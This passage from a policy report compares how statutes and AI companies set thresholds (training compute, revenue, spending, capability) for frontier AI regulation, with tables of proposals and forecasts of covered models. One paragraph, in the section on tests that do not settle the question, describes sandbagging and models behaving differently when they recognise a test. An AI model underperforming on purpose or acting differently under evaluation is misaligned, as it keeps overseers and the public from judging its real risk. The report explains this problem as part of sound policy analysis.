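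The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which presents itself as a voice for "Little Tech", similarly argued in 2025 that lawmakers should regulate how people use AI, not how companies develop it. Under that approach, a developer would not cross any threshold by training a model, however large or capable. This approach has the same weakness as Newsom's focus on high-risk uses.

The proposals that included a trigger compare as follows.

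| Proposal | Coverage trigger | Escalation trigger | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | Capability, or compute as the easier option | None beyond the license | A new licensing agency |
| Microsoft, May 2023 | Compute at first; capability as a more lasting test | None beyond the license | A licensing regulator |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Frontier developers, with no figure | Each company's capability thresholds | The company, with outside checks on its statements |
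| Anthropic, July 2025 | Revenue of about $100 million or spending of about $1 billion a year | Each company's framework | The company |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | State law, unless the company has joined an equivalent regime | Set by the other regime | The company and the other regime |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | State laws as a base, plus undefined capability thresholds | A capability test before release leads to recommendations | The developer, after CAISI's evaluation |
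| Anthropic, June 2026 | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, plus AI revenue or research spending | A finding of significant catastrophic risk | An agency, possibly through a court |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Based on the June framework | Foreseeable, imminent risk of mass harm | A federal court, if Commerce asks |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Frontier developers, with no figure | Unacceptable risk; much greater capability for the waiting period | The government |

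### Which companies would each line catch?

Critics often accuse the companies of choosing rules that spare themselves or burden their rivals. 陈 (2026), in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, an article for the Chinese outlet Huxiu, argues that companies already at the frontier could adapt most cheaply to Anthropic's rules, while newcomers would have to pay heavily to enter the market. The article names five companies that would meet the June framework's tests: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. That list is probably too short, because Microsoft and Amazon also signed the EU's code for models with systemic risk, and a $1 billion spending test would not exclude either.

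Anthropic's coverage tests clearly cover Anthropic itself, and they also cover companies that the state laws do not. The efficient rival from the earlier example, whose dangerous model falls below California's compute threshold, would have the full duties under Anthropic's framework if its revenue comes from AI. The lab with few sales that the FRONTIER Act leaves in its lowest tier would probably have them too, since its $5 billion in AI spending over three years averages about $1.7 billion a year.

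The startup with $40 million in revenue would have no duties under the framework unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on research. This weakens the complaint about newcomers, who could grow for years before the rules applied to them. But the framework has no equivalent of California's lower tier, so if a federal law followed it and replaced the state rules, the startup would have fewer duties than it does now.

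OpenAI's 2025 request to California fits the charge of self-interest better. OpenAI had signed the EU's code and had an agreement with the US government's AI testing center, so it already qualified for the treatment it was requesting. Meta had refused to sign the code, so it would have needed a federal agreement to qualify. Small developers might have found such an agreement hard to negotiate. Microsoft's proposal to license data centers would similarly have suited Microsoft, which already ran some of the largest.

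The companies' interests also show in the powers they would give a government. OpenAI would accept evaluations that cannot block a release, while Anthropic's draft allowed blocking but made it very difficult. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* notes that when Anthropic published its framework, it was preparing to sell shares to the public and fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted. Hashim attributes the draft's caution to Anthropic's treatment by a "capricious executive branch". That explains why the company wanted a judge involved, but it explains less well why the draft required the judge to weigh the harm of blocking a model without mentioning the harm of allowing it. According to 凤凰网科技, Amodei says Anthropic sought the strictest rules that were politically achievable.

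A capability trigger would not necessarily be easier on newcomers. Khan calls OpenAI's audits and evaluations a "tollbooth" for startups entering the frontier tier, and says the effect depends on where the threshold lies and who pays. She suggests that with roughly five frontier labs, government staff could do the assessments, which might be faster and more independent than building a market of private assessors. A capability threshold with no minimum size could apply to a ten-person company whose model was good enough at biology. Anthropic's revenue and spending tests would exempt that company, so OpenAI's trigger, which it left unspecified, is the greater risk for investors in small developers.

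## Why do statutes use compute and money where company schemes use capability?

Lawmakers and analysts have offered seven main explanations: legal certainty, timing, the weakness of capability tests, companies' incentives, a shortage of government staff, the politics of size, and copying from one text to the next. Drafters gave some of these reasons while writing the laws. Analysts supplied others afterward, which may show that a choice was sensible but cannot have caused it. Motives are easiest to trace in California, where committees published analyses of their bills.

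The explanations also answer two separate questions: why laws use compute or money to decide which developers they cover, and why most of these laws do not specify which capabilities require which safeguards.

### Did compute displace capability?

Legislators amended SB 1047 to remove the similar-performance clause and the exemption for models without hazardous capabilities, and to add a cost test. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* says they made these changes after stakeholders objected that the bill would stifle innovation.

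Most of the other texts did not replace a capability test with one based on compute or money. SB 294, the bill that came before SB 1047, already used computing power in September 2023. SB 53 defined "dangerous capabilities" for a time, but that definition never decided which developers the bill covered. Its drafters later merged it into the definition of catastrophic risk, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the bill's September hearing. In the EU, capability is still the legal test for the upper tier, and training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP only creates a presumption that a model meets it.

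Capability also remains part of developers' duties. Large developers in California must publish the capability thresholds they use, and signatories of the EU Code must define tiers by capability. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, found that the rules broadly agree on requiring developers to identify dangerous capabilities but differ on what to govern.

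Part of the contrast between laws and company schemes therefore comes from comparing the laws' coverage triggers with the companies' escalation triggers.

### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in detail that regulators should use compute to select which models to scrutinize and capability to determine which safeguards those models need. They argue that some metrics are easy to measure and others track risk closely, but few do both. They recommend that a crude metric trigger only light duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model, or precautions that a developer can drop if they prove unnecessary. Burdensome, lasting duties should depend on a more precise measure, such as the results of those tests.

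Compute is a crude measure of risk because three imperfect links separate the two. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. But compute is easy to count, it tracks cost, and a developer cannot reduce it without either weakening the model or finding a better algorithm.

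Regulators in other fields use similar filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before doing a full ecological risk assessment. The EU requires online platforms to assess systemic risks once they reach 45 million monthly users, regardless of what those users do. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) similarly describes compute thresholds as a "simple and clean, albeit imprecise" way to select models for capability evaluations and other scrutiny.

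Using compute and money as thresholds assumes that capability will keep rising with computation. California's committee relied on this link when it wrote that AI progress "owes mostly to 'scaling'", meaning the use of more resources in training. Caputo (2025) explains that in the period of large-scale pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, regulators could roughly predict a model's abilities from its inputs and concentrate on the big companies that could afford them. Caputo also saw growing evidence that this period was ending.

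California adopted half of Heim and Koessler's scheme. Its law uses compute to help select which developers it covers, but doesn't use capability thresholds to set their safeguards. The EU came closer, because its final Code of Practice matches safeguards to test results, as Heim and Koessler hoped, though each company chooses its own tiers.

Their paper appeared too late to have influenced the 2023 executive order or the EU's threshold, but Anderljung and colleagues had made the core of the argument in July 2023, before either.

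### Knowing who is covered

A company that cannot tell whether a law applies to it may waste money on compliance or unintentionally break the law. *Legal Considerations* adds that vague definitions also harm the public, through weaker compliance and more litigation. The executive order's general definition required someone to judge whether a model showed "high levels of performance" at dangerous tasks, whereas a lab could check for itself whether a model met the interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

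California's drafters wanted this kind of certainty. The Assembly committee said the yearly review of SB 53's definitions should produce "clarity for developers regarding their obligations". The criteria for that review closely match three in the June report from Governor Newsom's working group, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025): how early a quantity can be known, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it.

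Training compute can be counted in different ways, however. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, point out that it is unclear whether the total includes computation used to generate synthetic training data, whether work repeated after a crash counts twice, and whether a failed experiment that added nothing to the model counts at all. Two states with the same threshold could answer these questions differently, so the same model could be covered in one and not the other. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for accounting standards, partly to stop companies from gaming the figures.

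Heim and Koessler thought such details rarely mattered, because training compute was growing about fourfold every year. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in their comments to the working group, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, agreed that companies' totals are usually far enough from the threshold to make clear whether they exceed it.

Which computation counts matters to a company near the threshold. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pretraining, since fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much computation, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. SB 53 counts fine-tuning too. A model whose pretraining took 9 × 10²⁵ operations would be just under California's threshold by Heim and Koessler's method, but over it by SB 53's if fine-tuning added 14%. By mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan cited estimates that the phases after pretraining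 took 10% to 20% of all training computation, and many observers expected that share to rise.

Revenue raises fewer such problems. SB 53 uses the previous calendar year's figure, which a company already has in its accounts.

### Acting before there is a model to test

A developer has to estimate training compute in advance to budget for the run, but it can measure capabilities only during or after training. Heim and Koessler considered capability forecasts highly unreliable, pointing out that forecasters disagreed widely.

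This matters for duties that start early. If a thief might steal a model during training, the developer has to secure the weights before anyone knows what the finished model can do. The working group argued similarly that a government can hardly expect a developer to follow rules about training data if the developer learns only after release that the rules applied.

The drafters considered timing, as shown by the Assembly committee's "before it exists" objection to SB 1047's exemption and by SB 53's coverage of training runs still under way. It would be hard to write a capability threshold that covered such runs.

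But most of SB 53's duties do not start that early. A developer publishes its transparency report when it releases a model, and by then it can have test results. Timing is a good reason to use compute as the trigger for security during training, but a legislature could still use capability to set the conditions of release. *Legal Considerations* notes that regulating finished models by capability before release is still possible.

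### Tests that do not settle the question

US law limits the lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, and a laboratory can test whether a toy complies. No test gives a comparable number for a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

In February 2026, Anthropic said that its preset capability levels had turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than it expected. It described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue strongly that their risk was low, but the test results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. To get better evidence, it supported an extensive trial in a physical laboratory. The results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

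Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that it is hard to prove a model lacks an ability, since a tester may have failed to bring it out. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can change the result a lot. Researchers also use competing benchmarks for what is supposedly the same skill, so a company could pick the tests that suit it.

A model might also score badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The company could train it to do so, or a deceptive model could do it without the company's knowledge. Any model that can recognize a test could behave differently during it, so its low score is weaker evidence that the public is safe. A court enforcing a capability threshold would have to decide what such a score meant.

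Experts disagree about whether outsiders can verify compute more easily than capability. Heim and Koessler thought they could, because a cloud company can confirm how much computing power a customer used without seeing the model. The working group pointed out that outsiders can repeat a capability test, whereas checking compute may require monitoring a developer's machines. Both can be right, because compute is easier to check when the developer rents its machines, and a capability test is easier to repeat when the evaluator has full access to the model.

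These problems may have influenced the laws, since legislators knew about some of them. In 2024, California's Senate Judiciary Committee complained that SB 1047 did not say who would choose the benchmarks, and the working group later asked which evaluations were trustworthy enough to use. Anthropic's account supports California's decision but could not have influenced it, because it came five months after the state enacted SB 53.

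A statute could use a capability trigger even when a model's capabilities are uncertain, by putting the burden of proof on the developer, as Anthropic's policy and SB 1047's early drafts did. Some harmless models would then get expensive protections. A legislature may reasonably decline to impose that expense, but it would be deciding who should bear the consequences of uncertainty, and better tests would make that decision easier without removing the need for it.

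### A reason not to look

If a law applies to developers whose models have a dangerous capability, a developer can avoid the law by not discovering the capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this kind of threshold would create "quite perverse incentives" to avoid investigating and disclosing what models can do. They consider this especially harmful because the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about the risks.

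Anthropic found a version of this problem in its own policy. Williams and Freund report that it rewrote the policy in February 2026 partly because reaching a higher threshold could require very expensive safeguards, or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. This incentive existed even though no regulator was threatening to fine Anthropic for breaking the policy, so a statute with penalties would presumably make it stronger.

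Requiring every developer above a compute threshold to run the tests is a fairly simple remedy for deliberate ignorance, because a developer could then no longer stay outside the law by not testing. Developers could still choose weak tests or interpret the results generously, so outside evaluators would have to repeat the important tests. The incentive argument is therefore strong against using capability as the only trigger for coverage, but much weaker against using it as a second stage after a compute threshold.

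SB 53 also gives developers a reason not to announce that a model has crossed a capability threshold, because a developer that promises strict safeguards at that threshold must keep the promise. Developers can avoid a compute threshold too, by stopping training just short of 10²⁶ operations.

This explanation comes from analysts. The California committees explained their choices on other grounds.

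### Who would do the testing?

If a statute used capability to set its tiers, someone in government would have to check developers' capability claims, and several observers doubted that anyone could. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that regulators might lack the expertise and that no mature market of outside evaluators existed. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a "dearth of technical expertise" in government. Arnold and Bernardo warned that state agencies might be unable even to keep definitions up to date. Some commenters on the working group's draft doubted that California could exercise meaningful oversight at all, citing its record on earlier digital technology.

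Updating a definition is hard even when the measure is simple. *Legal Considerations* recounts how US export controls in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, so the Clinton administration had to revise the figure repeatedly, and eventually the measure became useless. Federal rulemaking can take from several months to several years. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so a regulator that interpreted a vague capability test itself would be easier to sue. Congress can reduce that risk by giving the agency explicit authority to define the term.

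There is little evidence, though, that a lack of staff explains what lawmakers did. California removed the attorney general's power to redefine which developers SB 53 covered, but the Assembly committee listed that among changes made "to address opposition concerns" and did not mention staff. Illinois avoided the need for more government staff by making developers pay for private auditors. The EU adopted a capability test and then had to set up an office to apply it.

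### Sparing small companies

Drafters said openly that they wanted to protect small firms. Senator Wiener had defended SB 1047's cost test as a way to do this, and in 2025 the Assembly committee explained that SB 53 put its stricter duties on "better-resourced" developers. The committee counted the higher revenue threshold among the concessions to opponents.

SB 53's concessions seem to have made it more acceptable to critics of SB 1047. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, notes that several of them praised SB 53 as more balanced, including Dean Ball and Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The revenue test may not explain their praise, because SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its liability for catastrophic harm.

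The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected to the size test, writing that SB 53 should focus on "model risk, not developer size". Large companies had an obvious interest in that argument, since a revenue test puts the main duties on them alone. But Newsom's working group had also called generic thresholds based on a developer's size "generally undesirable", because a small company can build an influential and risky model, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown. The working group also worried that a size test would catch big firms in other industries that were only trying out AI. That problem barely arises under SB 53, because the size test matters only for companies that train a model above the compute threshold.

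The working group's main advice was to match the threshold to the purpose of the rule. It distinguished thresholds based on the developer, the model's cost, the model's measured performance, and its impact on the public. It suggested using headcount or revenue to protect startups, and test results to prevent the misuse of dangerous capabilities. Legislators wanted SB 53 to do both, but a revenue threshold only protects startups. The group accepted that practical problems could justify a proxy, but it advised against using compute alone and wanted lawmakers to be able to replace a metric as well as change its value.

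### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan give a principled reason for using money as a trigger. They argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers as organizations, because much of the danger comes from what a company does and not from any single model. A rule written for individual models could miss a foreign government stealing an important algorithm, or a disloyal employee sabotaging the company's safety systems. It could also miss the danger of combining two models, if one is a capable agent and the other knows more about biological threats.

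Some proponents of regulating AI companies rather than individual models compare developers to banks. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug changes little after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. Regulating the company also avoids arguments about when an altered model counts as a new one. The developer would instead report regularly on any major new capabilities it had found.

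Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They expect such a test to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do. A developer could try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but they argue that courts and regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one.

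They say they have no very good answer to the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to cheap models. They concede that a law for large developers would not be enough in that case, but they think the most advanced companies would still need rules of their own.

Their argument supports spending tests better than revenue tests, because AI spending reflects how much AI a company is developing more directly than revenue, which includes sales of any product. Their clause would cover the lab with $5 billion in AI spending and few sales, which the FRONTIER Act leaves in its lowest tier, if the lab spent the money at a steady rate.

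SB 53 resembles a mixed design that the paper describes as a possible intermediate step, in which a single model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations brings the whole company under the law. The paper appeared nine days before the Assembly committee adopted its first revenue floor, but the committee credited the figure to Anthropic. SB 1047 and New York's original bill had used cost tests before the paper appeared. The paper is therefore best read as a defense of a practice that lawmakers had already begun for other reasons.

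### One number in many laws

The 2023 executive order used the figure of 10²⁶ operations, and SB 1047, SB 53, the final New York and Illinois laws and the House bills repeated it. *Practical Principles* notes that a 2025 federal rule on exporting model weights also used it. Maldonado traces much of the same sequence in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* and sees "no strong technical basis" for the definitions.

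The threshold of 10²⁶ operations originally marked a significant step into the unknown, because the most capable models of the time had used 5 × 10²⁵ or fewer, according to *Legal Considerations*. It no longer did by the time most of the laws passed. Maldonado reports that xAI's Grok 3 exceeded the threshold in February 2025, seven months before California enacted SB 53. Legislators kept the number after it had lost its original purpose, which is good evidence that they copied it.

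Copying can also be a deliberate choice. New York replaced its own cost and distillation tests with California's definitions, so companies operating in both states now need to check only one set of thresholds. But copying cannot explain why the first drafters chose compute, or why the EU chose a compute threshold one-tenth of California's.

### Which explanations have the best evidence?

The table ranks the explanations by the strength of the evidence that they influenced the laws, strongest first, so a sound argument can still rank low.

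| Explanation | Evidence from the drafting period | Added by later analysis or experience | Strength as a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing small companies | Wiener and the Assembly committee said so | Some former critics praised SB 53 | Strong for the money tests |
| Timing | The "before it exists" objection; SB 53 covers intended training | Heim and Koessler on unreliable forecasts | Strong for compute as a coverage trigger |
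| Legal certainty | SB 53's criteria for reviewing its definitions | Disputes over how to count compute | Strong, though compute is getting harder to count |
| Copying | The same number in successive texts | Maldonado on its weak technical basis | Strong for the number, weak for the choice of compute |
| Weak capability tests | Complaints about SB 1047's benchmarks; the working group's doubts | Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity" | Moderate |
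| Shortage of staff | Public comments to the working group | General remarks on government expertise | Weak |
| Incentive not to look | Ball and Ramakrishnan's warning, with no sign that drafters used it | Anthropic's experience with its own policy | Weak |

The four best-supported explanations all concern coverage, and they do not explain why California lets each developer set its own capability thresholds and choose its own safeguards. The record shows resistance to detailed rules. In 2024, Anthropic asked the state not to prescribe the contents of safety protocols. In September 2025, a package of amendments meant to satisfy opponents of SB 53 removed the requirement that developers state what they would do at each threshold. The weakness of capability tests made resistance to detailed rules easier to defend.

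## How well do compute and cost thresholds pick out dangerous models?

Compute and money are easier to measure than danger, but a threshold based on them can miss a dangerous model that took little computation to train or cover a harmless one that took a lot. Some models already seem to be on the wrong side of the US and EU thresholds, in both directions. The risk of missing a dangerous model grows each year that a threshold stays fixed.

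### How many models are above the lines?

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, publishes the most detailed public count. It lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and 22 more that probably took less. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025. Only two of the listed models with a numerical estimate are above 10²⁶ FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI says the largest known training run was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

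Most of these figures are estimates because developers rarely publish their own. Where a company discloses the size of its model and training data, or how many chips it used and for how long, Epoch AI can calculate the total. Otherwise it often estimates compute from the model's test scores, based on how much compute other models with similar scores used. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For one Chinese model, Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵ when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU threshold.

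The figure for Opus 4 is even less certain. Epoch AI calls it speculative and thinks the true number is probably between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶, so outsiders cannot tell whether Opus 4, the first model to which Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards, was above California's threshold.

Forecasters expected the number of models above compute thresholds to climb quickly. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the total compute available for AI and divided it among models of different sizes according to past patterns. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) started instead from investment in the largest training runs.

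| Forecast | By end of 2025 | By end of 2026 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning, above 10²⁵ | 45 | 77 (range 51–119) | 165 by end of 2028 |
| Kumar and Manning, above 10²⁶ | 7 | 24 (range 12–38) | 81 by end of 2028 |
| Epoch AI, above 10²⁶ | About 10 | About 30 (scenarios 10–80) | Over 200 by 2030 |

The count of 33 in mid-2025 fits the first forecast, which had 23 models above 10²⁵ at the end of 2024 and 45 a year later, but that is only half a year of evidence. The forecasts for 10²⁶ may prove too high, because they assume that the largest training runs keep growing at roughly their earlier pace. Epoch AI had earlier calculated that the top models would pass 10²⁶ in 2024 if compute kept growing fourfold a year, but the first it identified was Grok-3, in February 2025.

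Epoch AI's counts also differ from the number of models a law would cover. They leave out unannounced models, although California's law applies to a developer as soon as it starts a large enough training run. They also include some models above 10²⁵ FLOP that are not on sale in Europe, which the AI Act does not cover.

### A moving relationship between compute and capability

Better algorithms and training data reduce the computation needed for any given capability. If a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and the requirement falls threefold a year, it will take 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year, well below the US threshold. After two years it will take 1.1 × 10²⁵, still just above the EU threshold, and after three it will take 3.7 × 10²⁴, below both.

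The threefold rate rounds a 2024 estimate of a 2.83-fold fall each year, cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Other estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of six. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI collected estimates whose error bars ran from 1.1 to 300 times a year. His own best guess was ten, with an 80% chance that the true rate was between two and 50.

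| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time to reach the EU line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 40 months |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 25 months |
| 10 times | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 12 months |
| 50 times | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²² | 8 × 10²⁰ | 7 months |

At any of these rates, the US threshold is out of date within a year, meaning that a model could have the ability and still fall well below it. The EU threshold lasts between seven months and more than three years, depending on the rate.

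Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least computation so far. That is arguably the right measure for lawmakers, who have to worry about the most efficient developer rather than the typical one. But the paper's estimate of 60× a year depends on trend lines weighted by subjective judgment. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also found faster progress among the most efficient models, about 9× a year, with a range of 3× to 40×.

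The data are also poor. Many developers keep their training compute secret, and models soon score so high on each benchmark that it stops measuring progress. Ho says that one of his papers assumed all labs had equally good software at any given time, and that a critic had shown this could make its estimated rate of progress up to nine times too high. Most of the estimates also miss improvements in the later phases of training.

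Small developers may gain less from algorithmic progress than the averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. Ho reports that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If many improvements help mainly in large training runs, dangerous abilities would spread to small ones more slowly. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the US threshold.

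Comparing two models directly gives a lower rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3, released five years earlier, but did much better on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Ho calculates that this is an improvement of two to five times a year. One pair of models is limited evidence, and the test was not about weapons or hacking. But even a twofold yearly improvement would put a fixed threshold out of date within a few years.

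*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that even lowering the threshold would eventually stop helping, because someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a small cluster that no government monitors.

### Capability from outside the training run

Distilling a stronger model into a smaller one can produce the same effect all at once. In the best-measured example, DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and took 3% of the computation. At that ratio, distilling a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would give a copy at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below every threshold in force. DistilBERT is so simple that it is weak evidence of whether today's most dangerous abilities would survive distillation. Still, compute thresholds depend on the link between what a model can do and its original training run, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*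 (2025) says that distillation "decouples" the two.

Distillation is easier when strong models are free to download. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, had reached the level of the leading closed models from six or seven months earlier. In August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* cited reports that another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was comparable to the larger US models. Neither source gives training compute, so they don't show whether these models exceed the thresholds. A regulator could have trouble finding out, since the lab could find only one Chinese provider that had published the summary of training content required by EU law, which is much less sensitive than a FLOP count.

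Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, also weakens the link between compute and capability. Developers use it after the main training run, and it can add a lot of capability for relatively little computation. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on this later phase, using a smaller model. Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If both estimates are right, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025 was below the threshold that California adopted the following month. Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary, with GPT-6 probably using more compute.

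*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that the EU threshold might miss such models unless regulators read "cumulative" compute very broadly. Both the EU and California include fine-tuning in their compute counts, but counting every operation does not solve the problem if an operation used for reinforcement learning adds more capability than one used earlier in training.

A developer can also improve a finished model's results by spending more computation when people use it. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and a developer can have a model try many times and keep the best result. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer on at least some benchmarks, though that gain came from reinforcement learning as well as from longer thinking. Epoch AI does not estimate reasoning models'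 training compute from their scores, because it can't separate the effect of training from the effect of computation spent on answering.

None of the compute thresholds surveyed in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) imposes duties based on the computation a model uses after training. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10²⁴ in one that samples repeatedly and reasons for longer. Developers are gaining the means to run models this way. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6 times.

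*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes scoring models by a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. This score would be hard to use in deciding which models a law covers, because a model's training compute is fixed but its inference compute varies with use. One customer may run the model for a few seconds and another for a week, and the developer cannot know in advance which customer will use the most compute.

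### Small models with one dangerous skill

Biology is the obvious place to look for the small but dangerous models that Newsom mentioned in his veto message. Epoch AI searched for biology models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and found none, so every publicly known biology model was below even the EU threshold.

ESM3, a model that generates proteins, took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of the American one. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could still designate it as a model with systemic risk, partly because the AI Act's criteria mention unusual inputs and outputs such as biological sequences. The argument works only if a protein model counts as general-purpose, which is doubtful.

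ESM3's training compute was about ten times the separate threshold for biological models in Biden's executive order. The laws in California, New York and Illinois have no similar threshold. A lower threshold for models trained on biological data would be just as easy to apply, so its omission has little to do with the general weakness of compute as a measure. Such a threshold would also catch harmless biology models, so it would make sense only as a reason to examine a model more closely.

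### Harmless models above the line

The EU threshold has the opposite problem of covering models that are probably not very dangerous. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about twice the EU figure. Yet Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a defense of these thresholds, uses GPT-4 as its example of a model that cannot design a bioweapon. Epoch AI's list of models above the threshold also includes Inflection-2, Mistral Large and the video generators Sora and Veo 2. A video generator might be useful for manipulation, but it is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon.

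In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's research center, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) concluded that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and using it to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

Anthropic's decisions allow a rough check of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 5 × 10²⁵ for Claude Sonnet 4, and 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic kept the two Sonnet models at ASL-2 and moved Opus 4 up to ASL-3. A threshold of 10²⁶ would have separated these models the same way Anthropic did after months of testing, while the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would have put all three in the same tier.

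The match is partly luck, given how uncertain the Opus 4 figure is. The models also came from a single company within a few months, so they presumably shared much of their data and methods. The pattern does not hold across companies. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Opus 4. By Epoch AI's figures, Grok 4 used at least seven times as much training compute as GPT-5. Compute seems to be a fair guide to which of a developer's current models is the most capable, but a much worse guide to which developer has the most dangerous one.

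Changing the threshold therefore replaces one mistake with the other. At 10²⁵ the law covers GPT-4, and at 10²⁶ it probably misses GPT-5. Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every new model within a factor of ten of the largest. They forecast that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. That would suit a regulator with a fixed staff, but it has the same drawback as the EU's relative definition of high-impact capabilities.

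### What money adds

A training-cost threshold goes out of date even faster than a compute threshold. Epoch AI expects the computing power that a dollar buys for large training runs to grow by a factor of about 1.3 a year. If better algorithms add a threefold gain each year, the cost of training a model with a given capability would fall by a factor of 3.9 a year. Matching a model that cost $100 million, the figure in SB 1047 and New York's original bill, would cost about $26 million a year later and less than $7 million after two years. Some strong models cost less than $100 million when they were first trained. Epoch AI cites comments from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train.

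A test of total spending can count experiments, reinforcement learning and other work that a FLOP count misses or undervalues, but it is hard to choose an amount that stays meaningful as spending grows. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, the year it published its first safety levels, according to Epoch AI. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure. The FRONTIER Act's highest tier starts at $10 billion over three years. Some of Anthropic's spending went to serving customers, which the act would not count, but the comparison still shows how quickly a threshold that only giant companies once met can come to cover every leading lab.

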